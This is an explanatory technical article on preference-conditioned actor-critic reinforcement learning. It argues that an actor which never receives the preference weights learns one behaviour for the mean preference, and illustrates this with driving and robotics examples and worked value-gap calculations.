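# Conditioning the critic but not the actor on preferences in actor-critic learning

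## Actors, critics and preference weights

Actor-critic learning methods train a machine to act by trial and error. They use two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. A preference is a set of weights that fixes how much each of several objectives counts. Designers who want one system to suit many users often train it on many preferences. Whether the trained system can respond to a user's weights depends on which network receives them.

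In a hypothetical example, a team trains a driving policy in simulation and draws new weights for speed and comfort at the start of every episode. The reward depends on these weights. The actor and critic both receive the camera features and speedometer reading, but only the critic also receives the weights, which help it predict future reward. Training goes smoothly, the car reaches its destinations, and the team ships it with a dashboard slider that runs from comfort to speed. When a passenger who gets carsick moves the slider all the way to comfort, the car brakes exactly as hard as before, because the actor is the only network on board and has no input for the slider's value.

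In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a policy in the CARLA driving simulator with four style weights (speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness), drawing new weights for each episode. The actor receives these four weights along with 154 numbers that describe the state. They then changed the weights without retraining the policy. Raising the weight on speed made the car drive faster on average, and raising the weight on comfort made it drive more slowly and with less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

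### Rewards that come as vectors

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, an action $a$ is what the agent does in that state, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting a little less. The reward is a single number in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in multi-objective reinforcement learning it is a vector $r$ with one entry per objective. The preference $w$ is a vector of the same length, normally with non-negative entries that sum to one.

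Linear scalarisation turns the reward vector $r$ into one number by taking the weighted sum $w \cdot r$. Suppose taking a bend fast scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for comfort, while taking it gently scores 0.5 and 0.8. For a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on comfort, the fast option totals 0.76 and the gentle one 0.56. For a user with the opposite weights, the totals are 0.34 and 0.74, so the gentle option is better.

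Preference weights reflect the relative importance of the objectives only if the objectives have similar scales. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, give an example with energy efficiency on a scale from 0 to 1 and latency on a scale from 1 to 10. A preference of (0.9, 0.1) appears to favor efficiency strongly, but an action worth (0.1, 10) gets a weighted sum of 1.09, while an action worth (0.9, 1) gets 0.91.

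Because the weighted sum is linear, applying the weights to the rewards at every step gives the same result as applying them to each objective's total at the end. A critic can therefore predict a separate return for each objective and apply the weights afterward, as many recent methods do.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of returns that no other policy's returns dominate. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note that linear weights cannot find solutions in non-convex parts of the front or enforce a strict ranking of the objectives. They still use linear weights, as most of the field does, because the weights are simple and easy to interpret.

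People with different weights want different points on the front. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) observe in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy from states to actions cannot satisfy all of these trade-offs. So the designer needs either a set of policies or one policy with an extra input.

### What the critic does for the actor

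Critics come in two main kinds, and they train the actor in different ways.

A state-value critic $V(s)$ estimates the return that the current policy will earn from state $s$ onwards. The actor tries an action, some return $\hat{Q}$ follows, and the update compares that return with what the critic expected. Leaving out discount factors, the gradient for the actor's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q} - V(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

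The update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference in the bracket estimates the action's advantage, with $V(s)$ serving only as a baseline. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the standard result that subtracting any function of the state alone leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so a push of equal strength on every action cancels out. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, though a poor one may not. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is widely used in current robotics, uses a critic of this kind.

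An action-value critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It has the action as an input, so one can ask how its output would change if the steering angle moved slightly to the left. With an actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ that outputs one definite action, the update follows that slope:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big].$$

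*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this deterministic policy gradient, in which the actor and the action-value critic learn together. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) points out that the policy update uses the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action and doesn't use the value itself directly. The widely used algorithms DDPG and TD3 work this way, and Surmann and colleagues control their car with a version of TD3.

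Errors in the two kinds of critic affect the actor differently. A crude $V(s)$ mostly adds noise to the actor's updates, at least when $\hat{Q}$ is estimated from rewards that the agent actually collected. Many implementations use the critic's own predictions for the tail of the return, which introduces its errors into $\hat{Q}$. An action-value critic with the wrong slope moves the actor in the wrong direction.

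The team discards the critic, the reward function and the loss after training, and the actor alone drives the car. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes from this that the critic's inputs need not match the policy's, which permits asymmetric designs, where the critic gets information that the actor never does. For the same reason, the slider in the hypothetical car has no effect. A preference that enters only through the discarded parts can shape the single policy that remains, but users cannot change that preference later.

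### Where a preference can enter

The most obvious way to include preferences is as weights in the reward, or in the loss that the actor minimises. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) produces three variants of a driving policy with different priorities by using different reward weights for each during reinforcement learning, while keeping the weights for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area fixed. In the variant that favours comfort, a higher comfort weight and a lower progress weight reward longer following distances and softer manoeuvres. This works because each variant is trained with a single set of weights. If the weights vary within a training run and appear only in the reward or loss, the actor settles on one behaviour for the average preference.

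A designer can also feed the preference $w$ to the critic, which becomes $V(s,w)$ or $Q(s,a,w)$. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain why their critic needs $w$ even though it predicts each objective's unweighted return. Their policy acts differently under different weights, so it visits different states and earns different returns. Without $w$, the critic would have to cover all these cases with one estimate. This argument assumes that the actor already responds to $w$.

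No published method appears to give a preference to the critic alone. The closest is in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), where the critic receives the true condition of the thrusters during training and the actor never does. However, the hidden quantity there is a physical fault rather than a preference.

The preference weights can also be an input to the actor, which turns $\pi(a \mid s)$ into $\pi(a \mid s, w)$. Self-play driving research does this directly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), each simulated car gets twelve random reward coefficients at reset, and the policy receives them, rescaled to between −1 and 1, as additional observations. This produces one policy with a range of driving styles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a ten-number vector in the same way, and fixing its reward coefficients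 during evaluation gives a particular kind of driver.

An actor can be conditioned on preferences even when there is no critic. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) appends $w$ to the policy's observation and, instead of using a critic, evaluates each trajectory against others in a group that shares the same preference.

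Finally, the preference can stay outside the networks. The designer trains a separate policy for each of many weight vectors, and the user's preference determines which one to load at run time. *MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) calls this the outer-loop approach and contrasts it with inner-loop methods, which train a single policy with $w$ as an input. Outer-loop training is simple, and every policy in the set may be an ordinary unconditioned actor. However, each new preference can require a complete new training run, and the set of networks grows quickly with the number of objectives.

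For a single policy trained on varying weights, two choices remain: whether the actor receives $w$, and whether the critic does.

| Actor receives $w$ | Critic receives $w$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | One behaviour for everyone; de las Heras Molins and colleagues use this variant as a baseline that nobody can control. |
| No | Yes | Still one behaviour for everyone, with a better-informed critic during training; this is the car with the dead slider. |
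| Yes | No | The preference can reach the action, but the critic lumps together the returns of many different behaviours. |
| Yes | Yes | The usual design, as in Surmann and colleagues and Ambadkar and colleagues. |

The harm from conditioning only the actor on the preference weights $w$ depends on the type of critic. A state-value critic $V(s)$ without $w$ is still a valid baseline, but a worse one, because it averages over the returns of a hurried driver and a gentle one. An action-value critic that lacks $w$ and outputs a single number is a more serious problem. Its gradient with respect to the action points in the same direction whatever the weights are, so nothing trains the actor to use the preference it receives. If the critic outputs one value per objective, the designer can weight those outputs by $w$, though the estimates still blend the behaviour of many policies. *Preference-Conditioned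 Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), which uses an action-value critic, states without qualification that a preference-conditioned actor requires a preference-conditioned critic. This seems right for action-value critics, but it is too strong as a general rule because a method can work without any critic.

### From conditioned Q-networks to conditioned actors

Single networks that take the preference as an input originated in Q-learning, which has no separate actor. *DCRAC* (Nian, Irissappane and Roijers, 2020) describes the earlier practice of training one Q-network after another for selected weights until the set covers the useful trade-offs. This is slow and generalises badly when the weights change from day to day, as they do when the objectives are goods with fluctuating market prices. In 2019 Abels and colleagues replaced the set with one conditioned network,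 which they trained on two weight vectors at a time, the current one and a random one from the past. Yang and colleagues also published a Q-learning method with preference inputs that year.

Q-learning chooses the action that the value network scores highest, so conditioning that network on preferences is enough to make the choice depend on them. In an actor-critic method, a separate actor network chooses the action. If only the critic is conditioned on preferences, changing them after training has no effect on what the actor does.

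Nian and colleagues' 2020 method gives $w$ to both the actor and the critic, and it trains both on a current and a past weight vector, as Abels and colleagues had done. Chen and colleagues (2019) instead trained a general starting policy that needs a few gradient steps for each new preference, and Xu and colleagues (2020) evolved a population of policies with a separate network for each solution. Basaklar and colleagues objected that the population approach does not show the user which solution belongs to which preference. Their single network reached a hypervolume (the volume of objective space that the solutions dominate) up to 25% larger than earlier approaches on continuous control tasks, with an order of magnitude fewer parameters. Terekhov and Gulcehre applied the conditioned design to PPO in 2024.

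Preference-conditioned actor-critic methods from 2025 and 2026 generally give the preference weights $w$ to both the actor and the critic. MOMA-AC does so for teams of agents. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses an actor that takes $(s, w)$ and a critic that takes $(s, a, w)$. It uses a nonlinear scalarisation to reach trade-offs that weighted sums tend to miss.

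One network can behave very differently under different preferences. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to get up after a fall, with a preference split between saving energy and resisting disturbances. With all the weight on saving energy, the policy used about 463 joules and succeeded 62% of the time, while the same policy with all the weight on resisting disturbances used about 666 joules and succeeded 97% of the time.

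Giving the actor the preference weights $w$ as input does not guarantee that its behaviour will vary with them. Ambadkar and colleagues report that single-policy methods often produce a safe average behaviour regardless of the changing weights, even when the actor receives $w$ at every step.

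## What an actor learns when only the loss or the critic sees the preference

An unconditioned actor trained on many preferences has the same target as one trained only on their mean. The one-line proof assumes that the weights are linear and that training draws the preference independently of the state.

### Many preferences become one

Suppose training draws $w$ at the start of each episode, and $w$ affects nothing but the reward. Let $V(\pi)$ be the vector of expected returns that policy $\pi$ earns, with one entry per objective. An unconditioned actor behaves the same way whatever the draw, so it visits the same states and collects the same reward vectors. $V(\pi)$ therefore doesn't depend on $w$ and can move outside the expectation:

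$$\mathbb{E}_w[w \cdot V(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot V(\pi) = \bar{w} \cdot V(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights $\bar{w}$. Both set-ups give every policy the same score, so they have the same best policy. Instead of sampling preferences for such an actor, a team could put their mean into the reward function once and optimize the same objective with less noise.

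A conditioned actor has a different policy $\pi_w$ for each preference, and its objective is $\mathbb{E}_w[w \cdot V(\pi_w)]$. This doesn't split into two factors, because the returns now change with the weights, so a high weight on speed can coincide with a fast policy. Terekhov and Gulcehre maximise this quantity, which the field calls expected utility.

The averaging result predates preference-conditioned actors and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour and usually leaves some uncertainty about it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalises a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007): a policy that maximises return under the expected reward also maximises expected return under the whole distribution of possible rewards. An actor that never receives a varying preference faces the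 same problem, because it must use one policy for every reward that might apply. De las Heras Molins and colleagues make this point for PPO, describing leaving $w$ out of the networks as marginalising it, or averaging over it.

The mean preference depends on how training samples the preferences. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk in styles set by five weights: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet(0.5) distribution, which favours preferences that put most of the weight on one or two objectives, but its mean is 0.2 on each objective. Their actor receives the weights. Without them, it would train for a style in which all five objectives count equally, even though training would rarely sample a preference close to that. The reward for following the target direction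 and speed has a fixed coefficient, so that part of the task would not change.

### The value gap

Let $V^*(w) = \max_\pi w \cdot V(\pi)$ be the best return available to a user with preference $w$. For any single policy, $w \cdot V(\pi)$ is linear in $w$, and $V^*$ is the upper edge of all these linear functions. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*(w)] \;\geq\; V^*(\bar{w}).$$

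The left-hand side is the value a perfect conditioned actor achieves, and the right-hand side is the value the best unconditioned actor achieves. The value gap is the left side minus the right. It can't be negative, so under linear weights, receiving the preference never lowers an ideal actor's value, although a trained network may fall short of the ideal.

The value gap can be zero, but only when one policy is best for everyone in the training distribution. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, because value is linear in the reward, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy for each reward. If that minimum is zero, the policy must be optimal for every reward with positive probability, and therefore for every preference in training.

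In a single decision with two objectives, action A gives reward (1, 0), B gives (0, 1) and C gives (0.6, 0.6). The preference is $w = (\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ with $\lambda$ uniform between 0 and 1, so A is worth $\lambda$, B is worth $1-\lambda$ and C is worth 0.6 under every preference. Averaged over preferences, A and B are each worth 0.5, so the unconditioned actor always picks C and gets 0.60.

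A conditioned actor picks A when $\lambda$ is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. Its average is

$$\int_0^{0.4}(1-\lambda)\,d\lambda + 0.2 \times 0.6 + \int_{0.6}^{1}\lambda\,d\lambda = 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.76.$$

The 0.16 value gap is spread unevenly across users. The middle fifth of users lose nothing because they prefer C. A user who cares about only one objective gets 0.6 instead of 1.

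The mean of the preference distribution determines what the unconditioned actor does, and the spread determines how far it falls short of a conditioned actor. If $\lambda$ varies only between 0.4 and 0.6, the actor still picks C and the gap is zero. The two-objective version of Huang and colleagues' Dirichlet(0.5) distribution also has a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so the actor still picks C. But more users have extreme preferences, so a conditioned actor would earn about 0.82 and the gap grows to 0.22.

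Changing the mean of $\lambda$ in training can switch the actor's behaviour for every user. If $\lambda$ is uniform between 0.4 and 1, its mean is 0.7 and the unconditioned actor always picks A. Users at the bottom of that range now get 0.4 from an action they would never choose, even though their own preferences haven't changed. Choosing the sampling distribution for an unconditioned actor therefore amounts to choosing a single preference for all users.

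Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the behaviour jumps like this. They prove that the achievable returns form a convex region. In problems with finitely many states and actions, almost every weight vector selects a corner of this region, which a deterministic policy can achieve. A small change in the mean usually leaves the actor's target at the same corner, but the target moves to another corner when the mean crosses a boundary.

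They also give a two-state example to show where a value gap comes from in a task with several steps. The agent chooses between (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and between (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. A coin flip determines the next state whatever the agent does. With $\lambda$ uniform, an unconditioned actor earns 3 per visit to the first state and a conditioned actor earns 4. In the second, they earn 5.5 and about 5.58, since (10, 1) is the better choice for five users in six. Nearly the whole gap arises in the first state, where users are evenly split. Similarly, a car's unconditioned policy could suit everyone on an empty straight road but disappoint most people at every bend.

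The actions (1, 5) and (5, 1) also tie exactly at the mean preference, where each is worth 3, as is any mixture of them. Lu and colleagues point out that when the weights make policies tie exactly, an algorithm may return any of them. Designers often sample preferences symmetrically, which makes these ties more likely than with arbitrary weights. Two training runs with different random seeds could then produce visibly different behaviour with the same score, and an observer might mistake the difference for a response to preferences.

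### What a conditioned critic can and cannot add

The same argument applies to the critic. The action-value of an unconditioned policy under preference $w$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a,w) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot r_t \,\Big|\, s,a\Big] = w \cdot Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is a vector with one return per objective. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* uses a similar factorisation for a conditioned actor, but there the vector itself still depends on $w$ because the policy does. Without a preference input in the actor this dependence disappears, and so does the reason that Ambadkar and colleagues give for conditioning a critic that predicts unweighted returns.

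A critic with one output per objective doesn't need $w$, because the correct outputs are the same for every $w$. A critic with a single output needs $w$ to predict the return for a particular draw. Its correct output is the weighted sum $w \cdot Q^\pi(s,a)$, which averages to $\bar{w} \cdot Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the draws. A single-output critic without $w$ learns this average directly, because regression on returns predicts their mean.

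All of this assumes that the actor has no access to $w$. In some designs that Terekhov and Gulcehre tested, the actor and critic share their first layers. If $w$ enters through the shared layers, the actor's output can depend on it too, even if the designer added it for the critic. If $w$ enters only after the two branches separate, training the critic can still change the shared features, but the action depends only on the state.

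### Policy gradients: REINFORCE, A2C and PPO

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. A2C (advantage actor-critic) adds a state-value critic as a baseline, and PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

For an unconditioned actor with a conditioned critic $V(s,w)$, and with $\hat{Q}$ now standing for the vector of returns that followed, the expected gradient is

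$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\hat{Q} - V(s,w))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{w}\cdot\hat{Q}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The critic does not affect the expected gradient because it is still only a baseline, with the same value for every action once $s$ and $w$ are given. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proves this for baselines that use any outside input the policy lacks, provided that the input is independent of states and actions. Conditioning the critic on $w$ can still change the variance of the gradient estimate.

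An actor might start by choosing A, B and C with equal probability. At the mean preference, these actions are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.533. The expected advantages are about −0.033 each for A and B and +0.067 for C, so C becomes more likely until the actor always picks it.

The individual updates are much noisier than these averages, because the advantage of A ranges from −0.53 to +0.47 depending on the user. The starting policy is worth 0.533 to every user, so conditioning the critic on $w$ doesn't help at this point. It would help an actor that picked A 80% of the time and the others 10% each. That policy is worth 0.16 to a user at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.86 to a user at $\lambda = 1$, and subtracting each user's value removes that difference from the updates.

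Even then, the baseline removes only the part of a user's return that is the same for all actions. Some users like action A and others dislike it, so the actor still receives conflicting signals one at a time. Replacing every sampled preference with the mean $\bar{w}$ removes that noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. So if the actor cannot receive the preference, training on the mean is simpler than adding the preference to the critic.

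PPO's clipping complicates the averaging slightly. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates and tracks the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one. Once $\rho$ has moved more than a small margin $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the sample stops contributing to the gradient. Huang and colleagues compare applying the weights to the rewards, to the advantages before clipping, and to separately clipped losses for each objective.

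If the weights apply to separately clipped losses, as they also do in Ambadkar and colleagues' method, the result is exact, because with an unconditioned actor and exact critics nothing inside those losses depends on $w$ and only the mean weights matter. If the weights apply before clipping, they determine the sign of the combined advantage, and clipping treats the two signs differently. Suppose an action has become more likely and its ratio has passed $1+\epsilon$. Samples from users who like the action then stop contributing to the gradient, while samples from users who dislike it still push its probability down, so disagreement between users restrains the increase. The first update on each batch is unaffected because every ratio is then 1, so clipping mainly limits how far a batch can move the policy.

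Rescaling the advantages separately for each preference changes which preference the actor trains for. If the code divides each preference's advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma(w)$, preferences whose advantages have a small spread count for more. The actor still trains for one preference for everyone, which is now the weighted mean $\mathbb{E}[w/\sigma(w)]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[1/\sigma(w)]$ at that stage of training.

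### Following the critic's slope: DDPG and TD3

DDPG and TD3 train the actor on the critic's slope alone, so one might expect conditioning the critic to matter more. With exact values, however, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,w}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\, w\cdot Q(s,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\, \bar{w}\cdot Q(s,a)\big],$$

with both slopes taken at $a=\mu_\theta(s)$. The conditioned critic gives a correct slope for each preference, and the actor follows the average of these slopes because it has a single output for the state.

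Suppose half the users want the action −1 and value action $a$ at $-(a+1)^2$, while the other half want +1 and value it at $-(a-1)^2$. The slopes are $-2(a+1)$ and $-2(a-1)$, which average to $-2a$. An actor that can't see the preference follows this average and settles at 0. Every user then gets a value of −1, whereas an actor conditioned on the preference would give each of them 0.

If the weight $\lambda$ on the second of these values is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, a user's best action is $2\lambda - 1$. The actor still outputs 0, and the value gap is one third, the variance of the best actions. With quadratic values of this shape, the actor always outputs the mean of the users' best actions, and the gap equals their variance.

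This is a special property of quadratic values. If some passengers prefer to pass an obstacle in the road on the left and others on the right, and all of them put a heavy penalty on hitting it, the average of their values has a peak on each side and a deep trough in the middle. An actor that climbs this average ends up passing on the same side for all passengers. An actor that learned by squared error to copy each passenger's favourite steering angle would average the actions instead of their values, and could drive into the obstacle.

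TD3 departs slightly from the exact result because it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to compute training targets. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations* takes this minimum after applying the weights, so the critic that supplies the estimate may change with the preference. With exact critics, the two estimates are equal and the departure disappears.

### Soft actor-critic and weighted regression

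Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards the actor for keeping some randomness, with a temperature $\alpha$ that sets how much. Its actor update minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the policy and a target that favours high-value actions. Kubo and colleagues use an update of this kind for their conditioned actor. For preference $w$ the target is

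$$p_w(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(w\cdot Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

An unconditioned actor has to fit all these targets with one distribution. In the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_w)$, the only term that contains both $w$ and the policy is the expected value of $w \cdot Q(s,a)/\alpha$. Averaging over $w$ therefore averages the values before the exponential applies:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\bar{w}\cdot Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

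With a temperature of 0.1 in the three-action example, this gives C a probability of 58% and A and B 21% each. The policy averages about 0.56, a little less than the 0.60 from always picking C, because it sometimes picks A or B. Lowering the temperature makes the policy pick C more often.

Kubo and colleagues' exact update for small problems multiplies the previous policy by the exponential term instead of starting again from a uniform policy, so its effect compounds and the long-run result is different. In this example, with linear weights and an unconditioned actor, the probability of C is the same 58% after the first update but reaches about 99% after five.

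Weighted regression can produce a very different policy. Methods of this type collect actions, weight each one by the exponential of its value or advantage, and fit the actor to the weighted actions as in supervised learning. If the weights for each preference add up to one, and the data contain A, B and C equally often, the actor minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi)$. The policy and the target have swapped places in the divergence, and the solution is now

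$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(a \mid s)\big].$$

This averages the users' individual policies instead of the values. At a temperature of 0.1, C gets only 24% of the probability. As the temperature approaches zero, each $p_w$ puts all its probability on that user's favourite action. Since 40% of users favour A, 40% favour B and 20% favour C, the actor picks A, B and C with those probabilities. It then earns 0.52, less than the 0.533 from choosing uniformly at random.

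Without normalisation the result is more extreme, because users with strong preferences have higher values for their favourite actions and the exponential magnifies the difference. At a temperature of 0.1, the share of C falls to 8%.

Weighted regression is also an exception to the rule that a critic's baseline cancels out. Subtracting $V(s,w)$ inside the exponential multiplies all of one preference's weights at a given state by the same factor, which changes how much that preference counts. Conditioning the critic can therefore change the learned policy, though the policy still cannot adapt to an individual user.

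### Compromise or mixture

A policy's "average behaviour" can mean either a compromise or a mixture. A compromise is an action that does reasonably well for the average preference, such as C or a steering angle of 0. In a mixture, the policy picks actions that suit different users, without regard to who the user is.

| Policy | Shares of A, B and C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned, policy gradient | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.60 |
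| Unconditioned, SAC at temperature 0.1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 0.56 |
| Uniformly random | 33% each | 0.53 |
| Unconditioned, normalised weighted regression at low temperature | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.52 |
| Conditioned, always choosing the user's best action | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.76 |

The mixture and the conditioned actor choose the three actions equally often, so no one could tell them apart from a log of their actions alone. The difference between 0.52 and 0.76 comes entirely from whether each action goes to the users who want it.

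Expected utility, a common metric, can also be misleading for a mixture. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues define it for evaluation, it scores each preference by the best of the returns that a policy has produced. They warn that this assumes the agent always executes the best policy for the given preference. If an evaluator ran the mixture for enough episodes to see all three outcomes, the metric would come to 0.76, the same as for the conditioned actor.

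A mixture can be worse in tasks with many steps than in the three-action example, which has only one. A driving policy that samples a new action at every step might brake as one kind of passenger would want, then accelerate as another would.

### When the preference depends on the state

The derivation assumes that the state carries no information about $w$. If it does, the actor can use that information and trains for the mean preference given what it observes. *Supervised Reward Inference* proves its result for this conditional mean, where the observation is a person's behaviour.

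In one of its experiments, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the only demonstrations were gestures that reached towards the goal without picking anything up. The method inferred a reward from the gestures and trained a policy on it. The policy scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward, while methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

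A little information can close most of the gap in the three-action example too. If the state includes a flag that shows whether $\lambda$ is above or below 0.5, the mean of $\lambda$ is 0.75 when the flag is up, so the actor picks A. It picks B when the flag is down. Its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.76 for a fully conditioned actor. But if the flag is right only 70% of the time, the mean when it is up falls to 0.6, A only ties with C, and the flag no longer increases the actor's reward.

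Such correlations can arise by accident. If the training routes through city centres happen to be paired with comfort-heavy weights, the car will drive gently in city centres for every passenger. A tester who sees the behaviour change from place to place might conclude that the car is responding to the passenger's preference, although moving the slider would not change how the car drives.

The mean given the state can also depend on the actor's behavior. If users with different preferences start in different places and their routes later meet, the mix of preferences at the meeting point depends on which routes the actor takes. An actor with memory can infer the preference more directly if it receives the weighted reward as an input. In a repeated version of the three-action problem, choosing A once reveals $\lambda$ exactly, so the actor could choose correctly from the second round on. This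 works after deployment only if the system still receives the reward.

Some training methods make $w$ depend on the actions. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines one such method, hindsight relabelling, which replaces the preferences requested during an episode with the trade-off the episode achieved. A simulated hopper that falls within a few dozen steps achieves only a narrow trade-off, and relabelling replaces every preference requested in that episode with that trade-off.

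Relabelling would change the target for an unconditioned actor. Choosing A achieves (1, 0), so relabelling sets the weights to (1, 0) and makes A worth 1. B becomes worth 1 in the same way. C achieves both objectives equally, so its weights are (0.5, 0.5) and it is still worth 0.6. An actor trained on these labels would learn to avoid C, even though C is the best single action for the preferences the designer drew.

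### When utility is not a weighted sum

Moving $V(\pi)$ out of the expectation requires the weighted sum to be linear in $w$. With a non-linear utility, there may be no single preference that represents the whole distribution. *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) uses the utility $\min(qx, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two returns. The smaller of $qx$ and $y$ determines the user's utility, and $q$ sets the balance between the two objectives.

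Suppose $q$ is 0.5 for half the users and 1.5 for the other half, and the choice is between returns of (1, 1) and (2, 0.8). At the mean, $q = 1$, the utilities are 1 and 0.8. But the two groups get 0.5 and 1 from (1, 1), an average of 0.75, while both get 0.8 from (2, 0.8). An unconditioned actor that maximises average utility should therefore choose (2, 0.8), even though (1, 1) has the higher utility at the mean preference.

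The value gap still can't be negative in this case, because choosing separately for each user is never worse than choosing once for all of them. A conditioned actor would earn 0.9 on average and the unconditioned one earns 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. The formula $\mathbb{E}[V^*(w)] - V^*(\bar{w})$ no longer measures this gap, since applied to $q$ it would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

Kubo and colleagues use a smooth non-linear utility. At each update, their method turns this utility into a weighted sum, whose weights are the slopes of the utility at the policy's current returns. An unconditioned actor would follow the average of these slopes over all users in place of the mean. This average would change during training because the slopes change with the actor's returns.

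When utility is non-linear, it also matters when the utility is applied. Peng and colleagues distinguish the utility of the average return from the average utility of individual episodes, which are equal when the utility is linear. If a user's utility is $\min(x, y)$ and a policy chooses between A and B by coin flip, the average return is (0.5, 0.5), which has a utility of 0.5. But each individual episode has a utility of 0, so the average utility is also 0.

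If individual episodes are what matters, the actor may lack other inputs besides the preference. Peng and colleagues add the rewards collected so far to the actor's input, because the best next action can depend on which objective is behind.

### When the preference is fixed

An unconditioned actor is the right choice when there is a single fixed preference, because the actor has no differing preferences to average over. This is true even if the critic is conditioned, as long as the critic always receives the same preference during that actor's updates.

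*Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations* uses this arrangement. It stores many policies that receive only the state, and improves them through a critic that also receives a preference. The critic trains alongside a separate, preference-conditioned actor. For each stored policy it selects, the method draws one preference and keeps it for a series of gradient steps, so the policy moves towards that trade-off. If the method drew a new preference at every step, the steps would average out and again pull the policy towards the mean preference.

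## When an actor can do without information its critic has

Robotics researchers often give a critic information that the actor never receives, and the resulting robots work well. These asymmetric actor-critic designs succeed because the actor can infer the missing information, or because nobody could supply it when the robot is in use. Conditioning only the critic on a preference is similarly asymmetric, but the actor can't infer a preference that a passenger has just set on a slider, and the system could supply that preference directly.

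### Robots trained in simulation

A physics simulator stores the exact position and velocity of every object, while a real robot has to rely on its cameras. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) therefore gave the critic the simulator's full state and the actor only rendered images. The critic learned faster from this short list of numbers than it would have from pixels, so the actor got better updates. After training, the actor ran on camera images alone.

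The actor controlled a real robot arm in five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. It succeeded all 15 times. A version whose critic also received only images never succeeded. Even with the critic's extra information, the method failed every time without hindsight replay, which relabels a failed attempt with a goal the attempt happened to reach.

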